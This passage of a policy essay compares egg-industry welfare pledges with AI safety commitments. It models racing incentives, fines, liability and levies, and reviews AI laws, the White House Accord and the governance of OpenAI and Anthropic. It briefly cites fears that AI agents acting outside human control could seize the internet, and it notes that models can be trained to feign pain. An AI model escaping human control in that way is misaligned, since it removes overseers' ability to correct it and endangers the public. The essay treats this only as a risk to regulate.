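Van Horne and Bondt report that companies in the United States would have needed about 224 million cage-free hens, or 60% to 70% of the national flock, to keep all their cage-free promises. Producers expected only 51% of the flock to be cage-free by January 2026, according to WATTAgNet, and the share was still below half in 2025. Walmart, the largest American grocer, was among the companies that postponed their promises.

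One reason is that the companies making the promises did not own the hens. A farmer has to borrow money for a new building that will last for decades. Trejo-Pech and Thompson estimated in *Discounted cash flow valuation of conventional and cage-free production investments* that American cage-free farms would return 5.6% to 8.0%, less than the 9.4% investors could expect elsewhere. Producers told researchers they would be more likely to convert if buyers signed contracts that covered their costs, but many companies wanted cage-free eggs by 2025 without committing to pay for them.

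Promises about eggs were still easier to enforce than most promises about AI safety. Anyone can ask a company what percentage of its eggs is cage-free, and campaigners publish the answers and protest against companies that fall behind. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power had no yearly target, so outsiders had much less to check.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Most authors who compare farm animals with AI systems are interested in welfare. Jeff Sebo, who co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, treats factory farming as a warning in his book *The Moral Circle* (2025), because people built an enormous industry on animals before seriously asking what they owed the animals. The egg industry is evidence for his worry about delay, because once farmers have borrowed to build cages, any ban either ruins some of them or has to wait for years. AI companies might adapt faster,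 since they replace chips much sooner than farmers replace barns.

The evidence of sentience is far stronger for animals than for AI systems. In one experiment, lame chickens ate more of the feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did, and the lamer they were, the more of the drug they ate. No comparable test exists for AI systems, whose makers can train them to behave as if in pain. Animals are recognized as sentient beings in the EU's founding treaties, but 135 million hens in the EU are still in cages. Proof that AI systems could suffer might therefore change their treatment less than people expect.

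The biggest difference for AI safety is what competitors can win. Eggs from different farms are nearly interchangeable, and a farmer who loses some sales this year can win them back next year. An AI developer may hope for a lead that rivals can never close, which makes even a short delay more frightening. But leading AI companies earn far more from their customers than it costs to serve them, so falling prices do not yet force them to cut safety work the way they force farmers to cut animal care. The treadmill better describes companies that sell access to the same freely available models, since they have little to compete on except price and speed.

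AI should also be easier to police than egg farming. Van Horne and Bondt count about 223,000 commercial farms with laying hens in the EU, while the experts who led drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced AI assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). A regulator could keep inspectors at every one of those companies, but not at every farm. However, it is much harder to judge whether a model is safe than whether a hen is in a cage.

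### Animals in AI policy

Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argued in 2022 that AI ethics had almost entirely overlooked animals, although AI already affects them. Farmers use cameras and sensors to watch their animals, which can help find sick ones early. The same equipment can let one worker manage more animals and make crowded farms more profitable. If so, AI could become another technology that farmers must adopt to stay competitive, a pattern known as Cochrane's treadmill.

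Animals appear in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments on general-purpose AI that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must list possible "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. They must draw on the code's examples, which include risks to "non-human welfare", privacy, the environment and democratic processes.

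That gives animals little protection. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Animal welfare is not among them. A company must consider it when drawing up its list of risks but can decide that it doesn't qualify. Helping a farmer crowd more hens into a barn probably would not qualify, because less advanced software could do the same.

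METR (2025) kept the phrase in an example safety framework it wrote for an imaginary developer, so real companies may copy it into their own policies. Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh the interests of non-human moral patients, among many other things.

The code's rules on reporting serious incidents cover deaths of people and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, but don't mention animals. Since the law treats farm animals as property, a company might have to report that its model helped kill a farmer's herd, but not that it made the animals' lives worse in a way that raised the farmer's profits.

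## Which rules could stop competitors from undercutting one another?

A rule can make hurrying unprofitable even where competition rewards it. In the two-firm example in which losing is worth 20, a firm gains 12.4 by hurrying if its rival is careful and 22 if its rival is hasty. If a regulator catches and fines every hasty firm, a fine above 12.4 keeps two careful firms careful, because neither gains by hurrying first. A fine above 22 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does.

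With a fine between those two figures, the firms are in a stag hunt. If the fine is 15, two careful firms will stay careful, but if both are hasty, neither will switch, because it would lose 7 by becoming careful alone. So a regulator who steps in after a race has started needs a larger fine than one who steps in before.

If the regulator catches only half of the violations, a hasty firm expects to pay only half the fine, so the fine has to be twice as large.

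| Violations caught | Fine that keeps two careful firms careful | Fine that makes care best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| All | Above 12.4 | Above 22 |
| Half | Above 24.8 | Above 44 |
| A quarter | Above 49.6 | Above 88 |
| A tenth | Above 124 | Above 220 |

In the last row, both fines are larger than the whole prize of 100, and few firms could pay them. Better detection can substitute for a larger fine. With a fine of 50, catching a fifth of violations changes nothing, because a hasty firm expects to pay only 10, but catching half makes care the best choice.

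The rule also has to cover both firms, because one firm's care does little to prevent a disaster while its rival is still hasty.

Finally, the regulator has to penalize firms for rushing before a disaster happens, because a firm ruined by the disaster can't pay the penalty. This is harder than penalizing firms for accidents, which are easy to see, because inspectors may disagree about whether a firm tested its system for long enough.

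### When is a rule worth having?

Rules can do harm where haste is not very dangerous. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled teams racing towards a large prize, in which unsafe teams work faster but may lose everything in a setback. Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and the chance of a setback is p. If every team is unsafe, the teams reach the prize sooner and earn 1.5 times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. They would all do better by being safe if

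1.5 × (1 − p) < 1,

which means a chance of a setback above 33%.

But teams in the model copy whatever earns more, and that is often haste. An unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one. A safe team gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If a team meets both kinds equally often, haste earns three times as much before one counts speed and setbacks. Safety therefore spreads without a rule only if

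3 × 1.5 × (1 − p) < 1,

or a chance of a setback above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the teams need a rule to reach the outcome that is best for them all. Above 78% they don't need one, and below 33% a rule makes them worse off.

That last result is based only on what the teams earn. If the public bears some of the harm, a rule is worth having at lower levels of risk too.

Han and colleagues also included the detection of unsafe work in their model. Unsafe teams still took over when half of the unsafe rounds were detected and the risk of a setback was 60%. A team that was caught lost only its earnings from that round, which were tiny compared with the final prize.

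### What different rules change

| Rule | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and disclosure | The chance of catching a hasty firm | Nobody punishes what the auditor finds |
| Liability and insurance | The price of causing harm | The harm is too large to pay for, or too thinly spread for anyone to sue |
| Limits on speed or compute | Whether a firm can hurry at all | Firms develop in secret or find methods that need less compute |
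| Licensing | Who may train or release a model | The regulator is slow, or too close to the companies |
| Fewer competitors | How many rivals could overtake | The remaining firms raise prices |
| Compulsory publication of research | How far ahead a firm can get | Criminals and foreign rivals read it too |
| Agreements between states | Which developers the rule covers | Governments cheat where inspectors can't look |

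Limits on compute are probably the easiest rules to check. Several American bills apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of that size would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months, which would be hard to hide. So far, lawmakers have mostly used such thresholds to decide which developers must report, not to cap compute.

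A licence gives a regulator the power to block a model's release, but the American government has only asked for access to models before release. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an order that seeks a month of access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Making that month compulsory would give testers more time, but it would not end the race. A developer that submitted its model a month before its rival would still release it a month earlier, and releasing first would be worth as much as before.

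Reducing the number of competitors weakens the incentive to hurry. If one firm in the two-firm example had no rival, it would expect 95 from being careful and 75 from hurrying. In Gan's model of the AI race, a developer with one rival accepts another month of delay if it cuts the danger by 5%, while a developer with three rivals requires a 10.6% cut. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation, limits on resources and the entry of a cautious public developer as policies that can help in some conditions. However, customers would have fewer alternatives if the remaining firms became careless or expensive.

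Gan also found that full openness could work as well as a common limit. If every developer published its capability research at once, none could get ahead, so none would gain by moving faster. Each finding would also advance every developer's systems, so each developer would take account of all the danger its research added. But any delay in publishing would give a developer a head start, and developers could keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and covers only the danger of losing control of AI, not misuse, which full publication might make much worse.

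### Liability and insurance

Unlike a fine for hurrying, liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes. Liability matters most when the harm falls on outsiders, because the firm otherwise has no selfish reason to avoid it. In the version of the two-firm example where outsiders bear the harm, a firm gains 32 by hurrying, whatever its rival does.

Suppose the winner must pay damages if its system causes a disaster. A firm that hurries while its rival is careful is more likely to win, and more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, so its chance of having to pay rises from 2.5% to 22.5%. If both firms are careful, damages must exceed 32 ÷ 0.2, or 160, to keep them that way. Damages must exceed about 267 to make care the best choice even when the rival hurries.

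The winner has only 100. Even if a court took all of it, a firm that hurried while the other was careful could expect 69.5, compared with 57.5 if both were careful. Liability fails to deter hurrying here because a firm can't lose more than it has.

Compulsory insurance could solve this. Suppose a disaster would cause harm of 300, and the winner must insure against it before releasing its system. An insurer that only covered its expected costs would charge 15 for a careful system and 75 for a hasty one. The firm could afford either premium, and the difference is large enough to make care the best choice whatever the rival does.

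But the insurer must be able to tell the two systems apart, so insurance depends on audits. It must also set premiums for disasters that have never happened. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. Nuclear power is one precedent, since American operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident at any plant, up to a legal limit. This gives each operator a reason to care how its competitors run their reactors.

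Two bills before Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lawsuits suit hacking cases because victims usually discover the break-in and can add up their losses, but someone refused a loan by a biased system may never learn why, and may have lost too little to justify paying a lawyer.

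### Do current laws pass the test?

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models against any company that sells them in the EU, wherever the company is based. It can demand documents, test models, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market.

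If Anthropic's revenue for a year were twice what it took in during the first half of 2026, the largest fine under the Act would be about $1 billion, or 0.05% of the $2 trillion valuation the company was seeking. The smallest effective fine in the two-firm example was 12.4% of the prize. That example is invented and a valuation isn't a prize, but the gap is so wide that the fine alone would probably not deter a developer that expected to win the race by hurrying. Losing European customers would hurt much more. The Act also gives regulators less power over models that a company uses only internally, and it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

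American states have done more to detect violations than to punish them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and even the larger amount is less than Anthropic earned in an average hour in the first half of 2026.

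Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits under SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). New California laws set up a process for validating auditors, which matters because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by approved bodies a defence against some injury lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but a careless certifier could also have weakened liability.

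A state law can apply to developers based elsewhere, as California's egg law applies to farmers in Iowa. The White House has tried to stop states from using that power. In December 2025 Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026 his administration called a Utah bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days.

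The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike a fine, a suspension could stop a hasty developer before it beat its competitors. But the secretary could use this power only when danger was imminent, so it wouldn't stop developers from racing until then.

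As introduced in July, the bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November its co-author Lori Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that her version would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI models.

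Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, wants one national standard because inconsistent rules cost small companies the most. Fiefia opposes even a three-year freeze on state laws, since three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Either a national standard or state laws could stop developers from undercutting one another, but a national standard would have to be strict, and the companies asking for one have mostly asked for light rules.

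Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need Republican votes to override a veto, so Trump can probably block any bill that only his opponents support.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of protection:

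- internal controls on its models, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results

The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Crowell & Moring report that Trump called the approach "self-policing". It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company's auditor could therefore pass controls that another's would fail.

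The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

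The accord does poorly on all three parts of the test. It covers six companies, none of them Chinese. Its auditors may detect problems, but they don't have to publish what they find. Companies that ignore the auditors face no penalty, except perhaps embarrassment if the findings leak.

Gan applied his model to the accord and concluded that it would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much from speed as before. Audits could still reduce the danger by making safety work more effective. If they made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe in his scenario would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. Developers would respond to the lower danger by speeding up, but the chance would still fall to 66%. A common rule on speed cuts it to about 6% in the same model.

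Gan leaves out that the accord could matter more by teaching auditors to recognise haste. Regulators, insurers and courts can't punish haste until someone can recognise it, and auditors who learn to do so for a voluntary accord could later do it for a compulsory one. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". Such a law would bind the companies but still wouldn't limit their speed.

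### The calls for pacing

Some of the people building AI want to limit how fast it is developed. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July 2026 senior employees of several leading companies signed an open letter describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh report that the letter had more than 1,300 signatures by late September.

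The signatories asked for a way to slow down together, rather than asking their own employers to stop first. That is consistent in a prisoner's dilemma. It also suits employees who want to keep their jobs, though few employees gain by publicly criticising the race their employer is in.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. He feared that AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

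Embedded evaluators improve detection because they work at the company every day and might notice a training run that nobody mentioned, while an auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. A good precedent is the 1987 arms control treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other's country to check what came out. But those inspectors worked for the rival government, which could respond to cheating. If an evaluator invited by a company reports a problem, the company can decline to renew the invitation.

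Amodei's other two steps extend the proposal, first to American rivals and then to other countries. None of the three steps includes a penalty. A company that broke a voluntary agreement on pace would gain a lead and lose some goodwill, so the proposal probably needs the backing of law to last.

### Is an agreement to slow down legal?

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argued that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by endorsing a slower pace, and that subscribers would get less for their money. They object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", as Huamani reported, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

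Their argument has some support in law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court would not let competitors decide that competition itself was too risky. It is much less clear whether the companies agreed to anything in September. Several executives said publicly that they liked a proposal, which is far less than a contract.

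The objection also shows the problem with relying on companies to restrain themselves. A company can legally be cautious on its own, but it may then fall behind its competitors. They could avoid this by agreeing to be cautious together, but such an agreement might break antitrust law. Amodei anticipated this and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. American law is already more lenient toward joint research and technical standards, where courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks governments could treat standards for safety and pace differently from agreements on prices, though he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. Legislation is the simplest answer, because companies may campaign together for a law and would not be conspiring by obeying it.

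### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Critics such as Cory Doctorow warn that government action would mainly protect the leading companies. Compliance often costs about the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but about 0.015% of Anthropic's.

Lawmakers can answer much of this by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act would apply only above 10^26 operations, and its duties would depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fiefia's bill would have put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. But a generous exemption leaves more companies uncovered, and a company with a good idea and rented chips could become dangerous while still small enough to be exempt.

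The objection is stronger against some limits on pace than others. If every developer must advance at the same speed, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the rule lasts. Under a ceiling on capability, the leader has to wait while the others catch up. The leading companies would presumably prefer a shared speed limit, so a government that wants to slow the race without choosing its winner should seriously consider a capability ceiling.

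### What about countries outside the rule?

A rule for American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones, and talks between the two governments have not produced a common limit. How much this matters depends on the lead. Suppose the careful firms covered by a rule compete with one hasty firm outside it, with the same 5% and 25% chances of disaster as before.

| Chance that a covered firm still wins | Chance of disaster |
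|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 80% | 9% |

A rule that leaves out China would still remove most of the avoidable risk if American developers had a comfortable lead, but if their lead were narrow, it would mostly change who causes a disaster. Restrictions on chip sales to China could protect the lead while American developers slow down. Lau and colleagues report that some members of Congress want the annual defence bill to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. But such restrictions could also make China less willing to join a common rule, and a common rule would reduce the risk more than any lead could.

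A rule on sales reaches further than a rule on research because it also covers foreign developers who sell in the market. For example, a Chinese developer that wants European customers has to comply with the AI Act, although a military laboratory that sells nothing does not.

### Whom do these rules leave out?

Nearly all of these rules protect humans, and only from some harms. The White House Accord concentrates on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A biased lending model that cost a million people $2,000 each would do $2 billion of damage, but probably not in a single incident. Lawmakers could have the auditors test for such harms too, without creating a new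 institution.

Animals are easier to protect through rules on how people use AI than through rules on AI developers. For example, a law that sets the minimum space for a hen already stops farmers from using cameras and software to crowd more hens into a barn, and it applies equally to every farmer, whatever technology they buy.

AI systems have no such protection. A regulator can't fine a company for making a model suffer when nobody can tell whether the model has suffered. The egg rules avoid this problem by specifying how much space each hen must have, rather than how happy she must be. A first rule for AI could similarly require acts that an inspector can check, such as keeping the weights of retired models or publishing the results of welfare assessments. A fine only has to exceed what a company expects to save by breaking the rule, so even a modest one would be enough for a model whose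 weights cost a few hundred dollars a year to store.

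## Which forms of funding and governance could protect care from competition?

OpenAI publicly promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but managers could deny the team's requests for chips one at a time. The public learned of this only when the team broke up ten months later. Until a rule binds every competitor, other money and authority set aside for safety, ethics or welfare could disappear the same way. How well an arrangement protects them depends on who can cut the money or authority, how fast they can do it, and who would notice.

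| Arrangement | Who can cut it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety team's budget | Company executives | In a day | The team |
| A promised share of research spending | Company executives | At the next budget | Almost nobody, without an audit |
| A levy set by law | Legislators | Months or years | Companies that pay and researchers who benefit |
| A trust or foundation that appoints directors | Whoever can change its powers or pressure it not to use them | Days to months | The public, if the dispute becomes open |
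| A public institute | Ministers or legislators | Often within a year | Staff, researchers and the press |
| An advisory committee required by law | Legislators, though ministers can ignore its advice | Months or years | Campaigners and members of parliament |

### A third of the research budget

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

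Their list of research needs includes reducing bias as well as preventing loss of control, so the money would support both AI ethics and AI safety. It also includes making models more honest and reliable, which customers want anyway. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on research, $1 billion of it on safety. It could raise safety's share to a third by relabeling $2.33 billion of existing reliability work as safety. An outside auditor would have to decide which work counts.

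In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a developer that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Safety therefore gets about 9% of the research compute. On Gan's assumptions, raising that share to a third by taking compute from capability research would slow capability progress by about 14%.

The developer could take the compute from customers instead. In Gan's main scenario, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The developer does best to spend heavily on safety early, because what it learns from that work protects it for the rest of the dangerous period. It loses little by fixing safety's share in advance, even if nobody knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also makes AI more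 capable.

However, this model has only one developer and represents its rivals as a deadline. In Gan's model of three competing developers, each responded to a larger safety share by putting more compute into capability research, which cancelled part of the benefit.

### Levies

Legislators can require every developer that sells in their country to contribute, so that none gains an advantage by refusing. Britain did this with gambling. Betting companies used to fund research and treatment voluntarily, and some gave as little as £1 a year. Since April 2025 they have had to pay up to 1.1% of what they win from customers, and the government divides the money between treatment, prevention and research.

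A 1% levy on AI revenue would have raised $350 million from Anthropic alone in the year to September 2026, based on Mowshowitz's figure of $35 billion for the company's revenue. That is almost exactly what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has also raised the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

But protecting money does not guarantee that anyone will spend it well. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a fee to fund permanent storage for their waste. The government stopped collecting the fee in 2014 after a court ruling. The fund has since grown to more than $40 billion, but the country still has no permanent store. A levy on AI could fail similarly if legislators collected the money but could not agree on who should receive it. Even with funding, researchers outside AI companies would need access to unreleased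 models.

### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away much of any extremely large profits they make from AI. Researchers proposed it in 2020 mainly to spread the benefits of AI, but Bova and colleagues found that it could also make a race between developers safer.

They added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity towards rivals. A leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each firm values winning at 1 and losing at 0.2.

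Now suppose both firms promise half the prize to good causes, and value a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar they keep. Winning is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8,

and losing is worth

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

The loser benefits from the donation as much as the winner does, so winning is now worth twice as much as losing, instead of five times. Enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The leader's expected benefit also rises from 0.5 to 0.64, which is an 80% chance of 0.8. If the firms promised 62.5% of the prize, the leader would choose complete safety and its expected benefit would be 0.75.

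The clause fails if the firms dislike the causes too much. In this example, a leader that valued a donated dollar at less than a third of a kept dollar would refuse any promise large enough to bring complete safety. A leader that is already completely safe has nothing to gain from signing. Bova and colleagues' version takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal can stop it. They also accept that a company with such large profits might become powerful enough to break its promise and obstruct the courts.

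The clause would also need a low threshold to affect today's competition. The original proposal's example scale takes nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and larger shares above that. Under that scale, a company with $200 billion in annual profit would give away less than $1 billion, which would hardly weaken its incentive to win.

OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Investors had pressed for the restructuring, and the Japanese company SoftBank could have reduced a planned investment if OpenAI had not finished by the end of the year. A promise to share future profits is therefore most at risk when a company needs money to keep up with its rivals.

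### The OpenAI Foundation

After the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can require further safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own rules would allow it. The conditions negotiated by the attorneys general of California and Delaware include a requirement that directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security.

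The nonprofit's best-known use of its power came earlier, when its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep the company's staff without him.

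The foundation also loses money if the company does. If a long delay reduced the value of a $500 billion company by 5%, a 26% stake would lose $6.5 billion, 26 times what Manifund expected the foundation to give for AI resilience in 2026. A stock market listing would make such losses visible every day. And since most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, the foundation may not be much more willing than the company to accept a costly delay. The attorneys general have no shares to protect, so they may be the better safeguard, though they are politicians with many other duties.

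### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave control of its board to a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of directors but gives it no share of profits. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss CEO Dario Amodei themselves, so they would have to appoint directors willing to do it.

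The trust has appointed several directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but there is no public record of it removing one. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the board in early October 2026 had three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders, and one vacancy that the trust could fill. Amodei could break ties, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others until the trust filled the last seat.

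It is also unclear how secure the trust's powers are, because its governing agreement is not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He says employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Those with the most votes would therefore not personally profit from the pledged shares, though their chosen charities would.

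In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the company's governance structure. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, expected the company to ask for patience during its first years on the market while it burned billions of dollars.

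Shareholders who want the company to move faster can't easily force it to by voting, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. This protects safety only as long as the founders want to protect it. Once most founders have left and their special stock is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Replacing a majority would then take at least two annual elections.

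The listing could help outsiders challenge the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. If they fail to, Delaware law lets anyone who owns $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue. A safety campaigner with rich supporters could afford the shares, but judges give directors wide discretion. Other shareholders will struggle to argue that they expected profit to come first, because the company warned them that it might delay or abandon opportunities for its mission.

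### Public institutes and public compute

Governments can fund safety work without depending on AI sales, but their priorities can change quickly. In August 2024, about a month after taking office, Britain's Labour government publicly shelved £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and for shared AI computing. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer there, but researchers had lost time in the meantime.

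A budget set in law is harder to cut, but whoever runs the institution can still decline the money. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has acted against discriminatory lending, gets its money from the central bank, so Congress does not have to approve its budget every year. In February 2025 its new acting director declined to ask for the next payment, and that July Congress lowered the limit on the bureau's funding. An AI institute with similar funding would avoid annual budget fights, but a director who wanted to shrink it still could.

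Shared public compute lets researchers do expensive work without asking an AI company for help. Since January 2024, an American pilot programme has given academics access to computing power, data and models from government agencies and companies. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 advanced chips, in 2025. At the speed assumed in the previous section, it would take about a year and a half to finish a training run that 32,000 chips could finish in three months, so it is much more useful for studying models than for competing with the largest developers.

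### A public developer that puts safety first

A government could also build advanced AI itself and accept a slower pace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public competitor can improve outcomes under some conditions, partly by making private rivals more careful.

A public developer that is certain to be careful will only sometimes lead a private firm to be careful too. In the two-firm example, the private firm does best by being careful if losing is worth 70, but if losing is worth only 20, it hurries and will probably win. The public developer also has to be capable enough to influence private firms, and a government that funds one may be tempted to use it to race other countries.

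Switzerland is taking a similar approach, according to UChicago Harris. In September 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters, and published its training data and methods. Apertus is good evidence that public institutions can build a model openly. But it was well behind the best commercial models, so it gave their developers little reason to slow down.

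### Representatives for animals

Animals can't vote, sue or leave a farm that treats them badly, so some governments have appointed people to represent their interests. Britain's Animal Sentience Committee, created under a 2022 law, examines whether ministers have properly considered how a policy could harm animals. The law covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters. Ministers must answer the committee's reports in Parliament within three months.

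The committee can't block a policy, and ministers can reject its advice as long as they respond. It is hard to name a major policy they have reversed because of that advice. The committee makes neglect easier to notice, which could help campaigners, but a farmer facing cheaper competitors still has the same reason to crowd hens.

Austria gives its representatives more power. Since 2005, each of its nine provinces has had an animal protection ombudsman who can see the files and take part in official proceedings under the animal welfare law. The ombudsman can therefore challenge lenient decisions that would otherwise go unopposed, because the only other party with a reason to appeal is the farmer, who benefits from leniency.

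The Swiss canton of Zurich had an official lawyer for animals, who took part in cruelty cases. In 2010 he lost a case against an angler who had taken about ten minutes to land a pike. That March, about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such lawyers nationwide, and Zurich abolished the post at the end of the year. The lawyer had increased attention to cruelty cases, but he depended on voters who could easily see his work as absurd.

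Germany appointed its first federal animal welfare commissioner, a veterinarian, in 2023. Two years later a new government gave the job to a junior minister in the agriculture ministry. She has more influence inside the government but less freedom to criticise it.

### A representative for AI systems

AI systems have no such public representative. Long and colleagues ask companies to acknowledge that AI welfare is a serious question, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. They also propose that each company appoint an AI welfare officer to take responsibility for this work.

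Kyle Fish's work at Anthropic comes closest to that role, though the company's welfare measures have cost it little so far. An officer's influence will become clearer when one of their recommendations would delay a profitable product.

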